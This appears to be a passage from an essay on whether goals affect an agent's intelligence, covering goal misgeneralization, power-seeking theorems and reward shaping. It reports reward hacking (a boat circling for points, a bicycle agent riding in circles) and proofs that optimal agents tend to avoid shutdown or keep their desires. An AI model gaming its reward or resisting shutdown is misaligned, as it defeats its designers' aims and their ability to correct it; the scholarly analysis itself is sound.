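Equal opportunity to learn is the hardest condition to meet. Giving a player points for tools may change the player's goal, but it also provides feedback much more often. If the player then wins more games, the improvement could come from having tools as a goal or from the extra feedback. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing the performance of players that received similar amounts of useful feedback but learned different goals.

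### Experiments on learned goals

In 2022, research groups led by Rohin Shah and Lauro Langosco described what they called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something its designers didn't intend. In one of the Langosco group's examples, an agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce during training, but when the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent collected more keys than it could use.

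Unlike the game player, this agent was rewarded for the end, opening chests, but it still learned to seek the means. So if an experiment rewards one agent for the end and another for the means, both might still learn the means as their goal.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied learned goals more systematically. They trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in an 8-by-8 maze. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a new target.

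The researchers trained 108 agents in this way, one for each sequence of targets. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs, some of which included colours and shapes that had never appeared in training.

The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in their training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had not used to calculate them. They correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object about 90% of the time. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, although the reward depended on reaching one particular object and not on its shape or colour as such.

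Agents that had learned to seek a certain shape or colour in the first stage still valued it after the second, even when the second target didn't have it. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and valued the second target's new feature much less than they would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences as a short list of weights, one for each colour and shape, and scores each object by adding up the weights for its features. The method then simulates how training changes the weights.

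A simplified version with invented numbers shows why old goals persist. Suppose that all weights start at 0, that the agent learns every feature equally fast, and that each stage of training continues until the target scores 2. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 1 each. If the next target is a red diamond, it already scores 1 because it is red, so training needs to add only 1 more, split equally between its two features:

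red = 1.5, diamond = 0.5, cross = 1.

An agent trained on the red diamond alone would have reached 1 for both "red" and "diamond". The agent trained in two stages scores a black cross at 1 and a black diamond at 0.5, so it prefers the shape from its first stage even though its latest reward was for finding a diamond.

The full method lets agents learn some features faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including 190 additional agents whose training mazes sometimes contained a distracting object. It used 57 settings shared by all the agents and 10 weights for each agent, whose network had 4.8 million parameters. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real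 but fairly small effect on preferences overall.

These results are good evidence that the current reward function doesn't determine an agent's learned goal, since agents with the same final reward function can learn different goals. They provide little evidence about intelligence, because Brown and Young measured which objects the agents chose, not how much they obtained of anything generally useful. The study also covers only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with one training run per sequence. Larger systems may behave differently.

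### Why a value function mixes means and ends

Model-free agents often contain a value function, but inspecting it doesn't replace these tests, because a value function doesn't distinguish what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

Taylor's three-state environment, in which start leads to either left or right, shows the problem. In her version, without rewards or discounting, the value function must satisfy

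V(start) = max(V(left), V(right)).

If left has a value of 10 and right has a value of 20, start must also have a value of 20. The agent values start as highly as right, but only because start leads to right. Someone who saw the three numbers without knowing how the states are connected couldn't tell that the value of start comes from right.

In this small environment, left and right can have any values, and the value of start follows from them, so we can say that the agent's final goals concern only left and right. Taylor points out that this is an interpretation, because nobody wrote down a utility function. He adds that such an interpretation is harder to give in environments with loops or endless chains of states.

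Adding rewards doesn't remove the ambiguity. With the rewards and the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the values of start, left and right were 18, 10 and 20. A second agent with a discount factor of 0, which ignores the future, has the same value function if it receives rewards of 18, 10 and 20 in those states. Start is only a means for the first agent but is rewarding in itself for the second. If both agents move to whichever available state has the higher value, they will both go right.

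An engineer also can't freely edit a value function to give an agent a new goal. Suppose someone raises only the value of start in Taylor's version, from 20 to 30. In a larger environment, the agent might go a long way to reach start, even though the best state it leads to is worth 20. Taylor warns that invalid value functions like this can produce wasteful, unintelligent behaviour. She also suggests that a mouse's brain may encode something more like a learned value function than a utility function. If so, the brain may not explicitly represent the mouse's final goals anywhere.

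People who design rewards can confuse means with ends in the same way, often because their beliefs about how to achieve a goal distort the reward function, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Suppose the agent in the discounted example can also wait in start, and its designer, knowing that start has a value of 18, gives a reward of 18 for every step spent there. Waiting forever then returns 180, while going right at once returns only 36, so the agent waits and never reaches the state the designer cared about.

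### Trading beliefs for goals

Behaviour doesn't settle what an agent wants either, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to exactly the same choices. Taylor calls this the duality of belief and value. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action a with the highest

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability it gives to world w, U(a, w) is how much it values the result of doing a in that world, and Σ means adding up over all the worlds. If we multiply the probability of one world by 3 and divide every utility in that world by 3, their products stay the same. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, so we divide them all by their new total, Z. This makes every action's expected utility smaller by the same factor:

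new EU(a) = EU(a) ÷ Z.

The ranking of actions doesn't change, so neither do the agent's choices.

Suppose two game players have to choose between looking for tools in a mine and in a forest. They don't know whether the mine is flooded.

| | Probability | Utility of mine | Utility of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A, if the mine is dry | 1/2 | 6 | 3 |
| Player A, if the mine is flooded | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
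| Player B, if the mine is dry | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Player B, if the mine is flooded | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |

For player A, the mine has an expected utility of 3 and the forest 2.5. For player B, the figures are 1.5 and 1.25. Both choose the mine, although B is more confident that it is dry and cares less about what happens if it is.

Showing A and B evidence doesn't help to tell them apart. Suppose they both see wet footprints, which are twice as likely if the mine is flooded. A's probability that the mine is dry falls to 1/3 and B's falls to 3/5. The forest now has the higher expected utility for both, so they both switch to it. Their choices would also match after any other evidence, if both revised their probabilities correctly and agreed on how likely that evidence was in each world.

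An observer can separate an agent's beliefs from its goal only by assuming something about one of them. For example, the observer could assume that a player values a tool equally whether or not the mine is flooded. This assumption is often reasonable, but it is about the player's goal, so the observer hasn't inferred the goal from behaviour alone.

The same doubt applies to the agent that collected too many keys. It may have wanted keys for their own sake, or it may have wanted to open chests and expected to find more chests. Taylor notes that we could even describe all agents as maximizing the same quantity but disagreeing about which actions increase it. The tool-seeking game player would then want to win and wrongly believe that every extra tool helps. This becomes less plausible if the player keeps collecting extra tools after seeing many games in which they made no difference, but it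 remains possible if we allow the player strange enough beliefs.

Taylor uses the duality to argue against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Beliefs are unlikely to be independent of intelligence, so if beliefs can stand in for values, she thinks values are unlikely to be independent of it either. She considers this weaker than her argument from bounded rationality, because a defender of the thesis can say that some beliefs, such as opinions that no evidence could settle, vary as freely as values do. A simpler objection is that trading beliefs for utilities leaves everything an agent does unchanged, so it can't show that one goal makes an agent more capable than another.

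## Measuring intelligence without assuming a goal

To find out whether one goal makes an agent more intelligent than another, we need a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on the goals of the agents being compared. We can't score every agent by one agent's goal. As Taylor points out, it would be a fallacy to call a paperclip maximizer stupid because it makes few staples. Scoring each agent by its own goal doesn't work either, because an agent with an impossible goal would always score zero, while an agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist has already succeeded.

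### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure meant to apply to any machine. They describe intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment, in their sense, is a rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it receives after each action. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

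Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has 1/1,024. If these were the only two environments, an agent that earned 0.8 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one would score about 0.100, while an agent with the opposite results would score about 0.026.

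Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence is linked to performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Turning the formula into a test also isn't straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true score in the limit, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

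Legg and Hutter use rewards because an examiner can't explain the goal of a test to an animal or an unfamiliar machine, and has to guide it with food or some equivalent. They admit that this makes it hard to separate solving a task from learning what the task is. Taylor objects that the measure treats reward as a fixed goal. AIXI, which maximizes reward, gets the highest possible score. A paperclip maximizer that ignored rewards unless they helped it make paperclips would score badly, however well it planned. If we used this measure to test the orthogonality thesis, agents that maximize reward would be the most intelligent by definition.

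### Instrumental achievement

Taylor instead proposes measuring intelligence by instrumental achievement, which is how far an agent tends to attain convergent means. Energy, for example, is a more neutral standard than paperclips or staples, because her paperclip maximizer and staple maximizer would both need it. She presents this as a rough definition and warns that it may depend on idealizing agents as expected utility maximizers.

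The words "tends to" matter because a good decision can turn out badly. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets a note each time he says "Yes", but at the thirteenth note the man shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player who wasn't smart enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive, but that wouldn't make him more intelligent. Taylor's measure is therefore about what an agent would usually achieve across a range of situations.

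She then uses the measure to look for goals, in four steps:

1. Fix an architecture, which she treats as a set of programs.
2. Score each program by its instrumental achievement.
3. Group the programs that have the same score, and see whether they behave differently.
4. Ask whether something like a final goal or a utility function could describe the differences within a group.

Decision theory usually starts with a utility function and works out how an agent should behave. Taylor starts with the agent's behaviour instead, because a real agent may not contain a utility function. If a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer share a design and gather energy equally well, they belong to the same group. They then differ only in the object they eventually make, and that difference looks like a goal. If someone alters one of them so that it regularly digs a ditch and fills it in again, it gathers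 less energy and falls into a lower group, so the alteration has changed its intelligence as well as its behaviour.

A reader of Taylor's essay objected that useful means matter only over many turns, while an agent can show intelligence in a single turn. Taylor agreed that answering a maths question might be an example, but thought longer tasks were a better test of intelligent agency. Her measure is therefore better suited to agents that act over time than to systems that only answer questions.

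### A test with four end states

A small example shows how the measure works and where it goes wrong. An agent has two possible first moves. One leads to end state A, and the other leads to a junction from which the agent can go to end state B, C or D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there.

Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and we choose its values for the four end states independently at random from the same range. Each end state is then equally likely to be its favourite. A is the favourite for one goal in four, so going to the junction is the best first move for the other three.

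We can measure instrumental achievement here by the number of end states that the agent can still reach after its first move. If all the agents are perfect planners, those that prefer B, C or D score 3, and those that prefer A score 1. The agents that score 3 differ only in which end state they choose, so Taylor's method correctly identifies their goals. But it rates the agents that prefer A as less intelligent, although they plan just as well and reach the end state they prefer.

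The difference disappears if we test the agents in four versions of the environment, each with a different end state standing alone. Every planner scores 1 when its favourite end state stands alone and 3 in the other three versions, for an average of 2.5. So goals affect the scores of perfect planners only if the test environments are asymmetric between those goals.

Now suppose an agent values the junction for its own sake, looks only one move ahead, and doesn't care what comes afterwards.

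| Agent | Score in the original version | Average over all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner that prefers A | 1 | 2.5 |
| Perfect planner that prefers B, C or D | 3 | 2.5 |
| Agent that values the junction itself | 3 | 3 |

The agent with no foresight gets the highest average. In this environment, the measure detects a preference for keeping options open rather than intelligence. Legg and Hutter noticed a similar problem. If success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Taylor's measure would have the same problem if it gave too much weight to survival, which is on Bostrom's list of convergent means.

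The best defence of this measure is that useful things usually take many steps to get. An agent can't harness a star just by liking energy, because it also needs physics, engineering and long plans. A high score in a demanding environment is therefore good evidence of ability. A low score is much weaker evidence of inability, because the agent may be able to gather energy but have little use for it. If two agents are equally able, the one that likes energy for its own sake will probably score higher.

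We could try to remove the effect of taste by measuring what an agent *could* attain if it tried. Another reader similarly suggested that intelligence is the ability to steer towards a wide range of goals. Taylor asked whether a paperclip maximizer can steer towards a world with few paperclips. She thought the rest of the agent might be able to if the goal were a separate module. But whether agents have separate goal modules is part of the dispute about orthogonality, so a measure that assumes they do can't settle it.

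This affects what would count as evidence for Taylor's argument. If designers reward a Minecraft agent for collecting wood and it collects a lot of wood, we learn very little about its intelligence. We would learn more if the agent also became better at getting useful things that it had never been rewarded for getting.

### Which means suit most goals

The measure also assumes that some means really are useful for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for perfect planners in simplified environments. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get reward from there onwards:

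POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the highest return available from s, and the average covers many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If the values in the four-state example are equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, then A has a power of 0.5 and the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

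Their main results concern what is best for "most" reward functions, which they measure by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Under certain symmetry conditions, a move that keeps more options open is better than one that keeps fewer in at least half of the cases where the two differ in value. In the four-state example, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to the end states, and the junction is the better choice in 18 of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later proved a stronger result for a small environment where an agent can stay in any of four states, one of which represents being shut down. For every reward function, avoiding shutdown is best in at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions.

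These theorems support Taylor's idea that some means appeal to agents with many different goals, but they concern optimal agents, and real learners are rarely optimal in complex environments. The power of a state also depends on which reward functions are included in the average. If the only one rewards being shut down, shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This is possible because large gains under a minority of reward functions can raise the average even if there are small losses under most of them.

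#### How to count goals

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the results also depend on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the four-state example, if we split A into ten versions and give each its own random value, the side with A becomes the best choice for 10 goals in 13, although nothing important has changed.

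Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could keep agents from resisting shutdown by offering them Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it means we can't predict what agents will do by counting states.

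Taylor has a similar worry about the phrase "most goals". She cites Bertrand's paradox, which shows that "choose at random" can have several meanings. Suppose we randomly choose a square with sides no longer than 2 metres. If every length is equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that the sides are shorter than 1 metre. If every area up to 4 square metres is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. In the same way, a goal that looks typical in one description of the world may look very unusual in another. We therefore have to choose a way to describe goals before we can say that one leads to more instrumental achievement than most others.

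#### Gallow's three biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gets much weaker results than Bostrom's list would suggest. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving each possible world a random value, without favouring any world in advance and without letting the value of one world tell us about another. He then asks which choices a rational Sia would be more likely to make, and finds three biases:

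- **Less left to chance.** Among three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those with more certain outcomes. In Gallow's illustration, she chooses three options of differing uncertainty with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires in a way that guarantees she will choose the first prize. She may also care about whether her desires change. Keeping them gives her the better of two random values, while changing them gives her only one, so she is more likely to keep them. If the three values come from the same range, the chance is 2/3.
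- **More choices later.** If Sia can take one prize today or wait for a choice among others, she will probably wait, for much the same reason that most agents in the four-state example go to the junction.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because Sia, his hypothetical agent, can't be sure what she will choose afterwards. He shows that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. In his example, Sia can take a safe option and end the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death and the same choice again if she survives. A bias towards having more choices later makes her more likely to play. Measures based on open options and on survival would therefore rank the same agents differently.

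He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Taylor's measure is based on what an agent tends to attain, so it would give a lower score to someone who sensibly made this choice.

A defender of Taylor could reply that Gallow's random desires are nothing like realistic goals. We can't infer how much Sia values a world with a million and one paperclips from how much she values a world with a million. For a goal such as "make as many paperclips as possible", resources clearly help. This is a good reply, but it requires deciding in advance which kinds of goals are realistic, so it doesn't remove Taylor's worry about how to describe goals.

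#### Why power has no complete ranking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that most agents have reason to seek power. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another position allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the more powerful position also improves the agent's prospects for every possible goal, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

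In the four-state example, the junction doesn't offer everything the other move does, because the agent can't reach A from there. Tarsney therefore considers two looser ways of ranking positions that let us swap outcomes before comparing them. If we swap A with B, the junction offers everything the other move does. An agent with random goals is always at least as likely to choose a position that is more powerful in this sense as a less powerful one, and strictly more likely if the more powerful position offers some room for improvement in every direction.

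However, he proves that no complete ranking of this kind is possible without further information about the agent's goals. His proof works for three or more outcomes and is easy to follow with four. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. The table gives the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each position.

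| Position | One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes almost every outcome prefers the position that rules one out, while an agent that dislikes almost every outcome prefers the position that makes its favourite more likely. Neither position is more powerful for both agents, so the one a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of goal is.

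Taylor's measure therefore can't rank every pair of agents without favoring some goals over others, but it can rank some pairs. If one Minecraft agent has more food, better tools and more knowledge of the map than another, it is ahead for nearly any purpose. If one has more food and the other has better tools, there may be no neutral answer. Tarsney notes that the problem matters less when agents have a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let them bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Taylor's agents that harness stars are close to this extreme. But her argument relies on game-playing programs and animals, for which the comparison is much less clear.

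### Especially unintelligent and intelligent goals

Some goals plainly lead to little instrumental achievement, such as wanting to die as fast as possible or being extremely impatient. Suppose an agent can have one paperclip now, or spend ten steps building a machine and then receive five. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the five paperclips are worth about 1.74 now, so the agent builds the machine. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth about 0.005, so it takes the single paperclip.

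Legg and Hutter left this kind of discounting out of their measure for a related reason. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 doesn't plan much further than 20 steps ahead, and there is always some task that requires planning further. Taylor expects intelligence usually to increase with patience, although an extremely patient agent might waste resources on unlikely schemes to avert the heat death of the universe.

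Even on Taylor's measure, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the agent thinks badly. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If she stopped to improve her mind or collect resources, the milk would arrive later. A brilliant agent with this goal would go straight to the shop, and would score poorly because of what it wanted.

Taylor's argument depends on the opposite case, an especially intelligent goal, whose pursuit brings unusually high instrumental achievement. She imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics and can only have goals about arrangements of matter described in Newtonian terms. Some happen to want arrangements that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers. These machines use effects that Newtonian physics leaves out and can do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers. The agents that build them gain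 abilities that other Newtonian agents have no reason to look for.

Taylor admits that this is a strange case, because it requires the agents never to correct their physics. If they learned quantum mechanics, even the paperclip maximizers would have a reason to build quantum computers, and the special goal would lose most of its advantage. It is also unclear who should get the credit if the computers run new agents with their own goals.

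Her less contrived version is an agent that likes building varied and interesting things, and so would be more likely than most to come across unfamiliar physics by accident. This is plausible, and resembles how curiosity can lead people to useful discoveries they weren't looking for. But it also depends on the other agents being unable to work out in advance which experiments would be useful. If they could, they would do those experiments whether or not they found them interesting.

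### Serving a goal without aiming at it

Taylor's argument combines the claim that agents with different goals differ in instrumental achievement with the claim that a goal can be better served by an agent that doesn't aim at it. The first can be true without the second, as in the four-state example. Agents that prefer A keep fewer options open, but no other agent is better at reaching A.

Parfit discusses the second claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aims it gives them makes them achieve those aims less well on the whole. In one of his examples, Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but if she cared less about her books, she would find the work boring and be even less happy. Kate would therefore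 be less happy if she followed a theory that gave her own happiness as her only aim.

In another example, a purely selfish man is stranded in the desert and offers a passing driver a reward for taking him home. He can't lie convincingly, and he knows that once he is home he will have no selfish reason to pay. The driver sees this and leaves him there. The man would do better by his own selfish standard if he were someone who kept promises even when breaking them would benefit him.

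In both examples, the motive has effects besides the plans it leads to. Kate's love of writing makes the work enjoyable, and the driver can see the stranded man's selfishness. Such effects can hinder even a perfect planner, and they don't necessarily make one goal more intelligent than another. If every selfish traveller had the same difficulty with drivers, whatever they planned to do with their money, the second claim would be true of all their goals, but the first might be false.

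Parfit doesn't conclude that a self-defeating theory must be wrong. If Kate would be happier with other motives, a theory on which she should be happy can also imply that she should acquire or keep those motives. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can similarly reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that aiming directly at its goal was counterproductive and change its habits, or even its motives. But to do this, the agent must already understand how its motives affect its success. A reinforcement learner that knows almost nothing at the start of training can't work this out, so its designer has to.

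## Why a limited learner can do better when rewarded for the means

Imagine a combination lock with 20 steps. At each step, a learner chooses between two actions, such as turning a dial left or right. The correct action takes it to the next step, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The only reward comes when the lock opens.

A learner that chooses at random opens the lock about once in a million (2^20) attempts. The designer could add a small reward for every correct step. A learner that repeats whatever earned a reward, and otherwise tries the action it hasn't tried yet, then makes at most one mistake at each step, so it opens the lock by its 21st attempt. With 40 steps, the random learner would need about a trillion attempts, while the learner with the extra rewards would need at most 41.

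A learner with a better memory can do equally well without the extra rewards, even though this looks like a clear case of Taylor's first step, in which rewarding useful means works better than rewarding the end. Suppose the learner remembers where each action led, avoids actions that ended an attempt, and systematically tries the ones it hasn't tested. It also makes at most one mistake at each step, so it also needs at most 21 attempts. The goal of opening the lock is therefore a handicap only for a learner that learns nothing from a failed attempt.

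A small change to the learning method can remove the handicap. Q-learning, a common model-free method, keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the Q-value of the action it took towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. If all the Q-values start at zero and the learner breaks ties at random, no Q-value changes until the lock first opens. Even then, only the last step's Q-value rises, and the learner must reach that step again by luck before the previous step's Q-value can rise. The learner needs about two million attempts on average to learn the whole combination.

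Now suppose that the Q-values start at the full reward for opening the lock and there is no discounting. The estimate for an action then falls only if the action is wrong, so the learner switches after each mistake. It needs at most 21 attempts, with the same reward function and updating rule.

### Bonuses that keep the ranking of policies

Extra rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour is best, but they don't have to. In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that never does. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, sets out the idea. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. An agent that moves from s to s′ then receives its usual reward plus

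F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent about as much.

The theorem is that this bonus leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. To prove it, take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted bonuses along the path add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

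The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term. After n steps, all that remains is −Φ(s₀) and a last term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which shrinks to nothing if γ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit. Therefore

return with bonuses = original return − Φ(s₀).

The agent's policy doesn't affect its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If γ equals 1, the proof also requires every attempt to end in a state with a potential of 0. Klassen gives a different proof, which subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the value of an action. He also points out that the result covers every policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

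In the combination lock, the potential could be the number of correct steps so far, with γ = 1 and a potential of 0 once an attempt ends. Each correct step before the last then earns 1 point. A mistake after 12 correct steps loses 12 points, so a failed attempt adds up to zero, as it did without bonuses. If opening the lock is worth 100 points, a successful attempt still adds up to 100. But the learner now finds out at each step whether it acted correctly, so the limit of 21 attempts applies again.

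The most informative potential is the true value function. In the earlier environment with three states, start had a value of 18, left 10 and right 20. If those are the potentials, going right from start earns 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0, while going left earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 18 = −9. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would now choose correctly. In practice, the designer usually doesn't know the true values, so the potential is a guess. Klassen describes a grid on which an agent has to collect numbered flags in order, with a potential that rises with each flag. This rewards the agent for the means without changing which policy is best.

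#### Whether such a bonus changes the goal

If two reward functions put all policies in the same order from every starting state, they seem to represent the same goal. A person who prefers tea to coffee has the same preference whether we write the utilities as 2 and 1 or as 12 and 11. On this view, the learner that gets potential-based bonuses still has the goal of opening the lock, and the designer has only given it better instruction.

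Wiewiora's 2003 proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* supports this reading. It shows that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. This is why high starting values worked so well in the lock. They are equivalent to giving every state a potential of 100 until the attempt ends, which amounts to a penalty of 100 for a mistake. Since starting values are more like beliefs than goals, the bonus changes what the agent initially expects without changing its goal.

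This weakens the first step of Taylor's argument. Some reward functions still lead to more success than others under the same learning method. But if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, a difference in success shows only that the method is sensitive to how the designer writes the goal down. To show that the method works better with some goals than with others, Taylor needs bonuses that change the ranking. Her Minecraft example may include such bonuses, since a player that keeps its points for wood after burning the wood is not getting a potential-based bonus.

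A bonus can change how suboptimal policies rank without changing which policy is best. Suppose the designer gives a point for each correct step in the lock and never takes any back. A policy that fails at step 19 now outranks one that fails at step 3, though both earned nothing before, and opening the lock is still best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterising the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. A perfect agent would behave the same under any of them, but an imperfect one might end up with different suboptimal policies.

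### Bonuses that change the best policy

Klassen illustrates how easily a bonus can go wrong. A cyclist loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching a goal a few moves to the right. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. A move to the right now gains 2 points and a move to the left loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. A cyclist that keeps going back and forth eventually earns more than one that reaches the goal. A potential-based bonus would also subtract 3 points for each move to the left, so a round trip would lose 2 points, as it did before the bonus was added.

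This happened in practice in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where an agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, according to a passage from the paper that Klassen quotes. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

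OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress around it. The researchers rewarded their agent with the game score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) uses the game as an example of a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it wasn't potential-based.

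The boat was good at what its reward function specified, so its failure to finish the race isn't evidence of low intelligence. But the case shows that rewarding the means can produce a competent agent that is useless for the designer's objective. Much larger systems still go wrong in similar ways. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively, apparently because a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured outputs that mentioned them.

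Curiosity bonuses raise the same problem. They are meant to help in any environment, so they reward something general, such as visiting new states, acting unpredictably or meeting things the agent failed to predict. Rewarding surprise makes sense as long as the surprises come from things the agent has yet to learn. But an agent that finds a television switching channels at random can be surprised, and rewarded, forever without learning anything. Rewarding accurate predictions instead is no safer, as Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) point out in *BAMDP Shaping*, because the agent may sit in front of a blank wall.

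### Choosing a reward to suit the agent

A designer could also set aside the question of what a reward ought to express and simply look for the reward that works best. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call the result the optimal reward function. Its definition requires an agent with a fixed learning method, a set of environments it might live in, a set of reward functions it could use, and an objective by which someone judges its whole life. The optimal reward function is then

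r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h),

where h is the history of one life of the agent with reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the score of that life on the objective. The agent never sees F. It learns only from r.

The set of reward functions has to include the objective itself, expressed as a reward. The optimal reward can therefore never do worse than the objective on average, and it may do better. Singh and colleagues expect the optimal reward to capture what all the environments have in common, while each agent learns what is particular to its own. If food always comes in boxes but the boxes are in different places in each environment, a reward for opening boxes is useful everywhere, and each agent has to learn how to reach them.

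Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, link the gain to the agent's limitations. An agent without limitations would remember everything it had seen, know what kinds of environment were possible, and account for its own future learning when it planned. It would already explore whenever exploring served the objective, so giving it a different reward could not improve its behaviour. A bounded agent finds only the behaviour that its memory, foresight and learning rule allow, which falls short of the best for its reward. With a different reward, the same agent may behave in a way that scores higher on the objective.

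Sorg and colleagues present the claim about unbounded agents as a conjecture. It is nearly true by definition, because they let an unbounded agent be any rule that turns histories into actions, and no agent can do better than the best such rule. The claim about bounded agents needs experimental evidence, and the two papers report several experiments.

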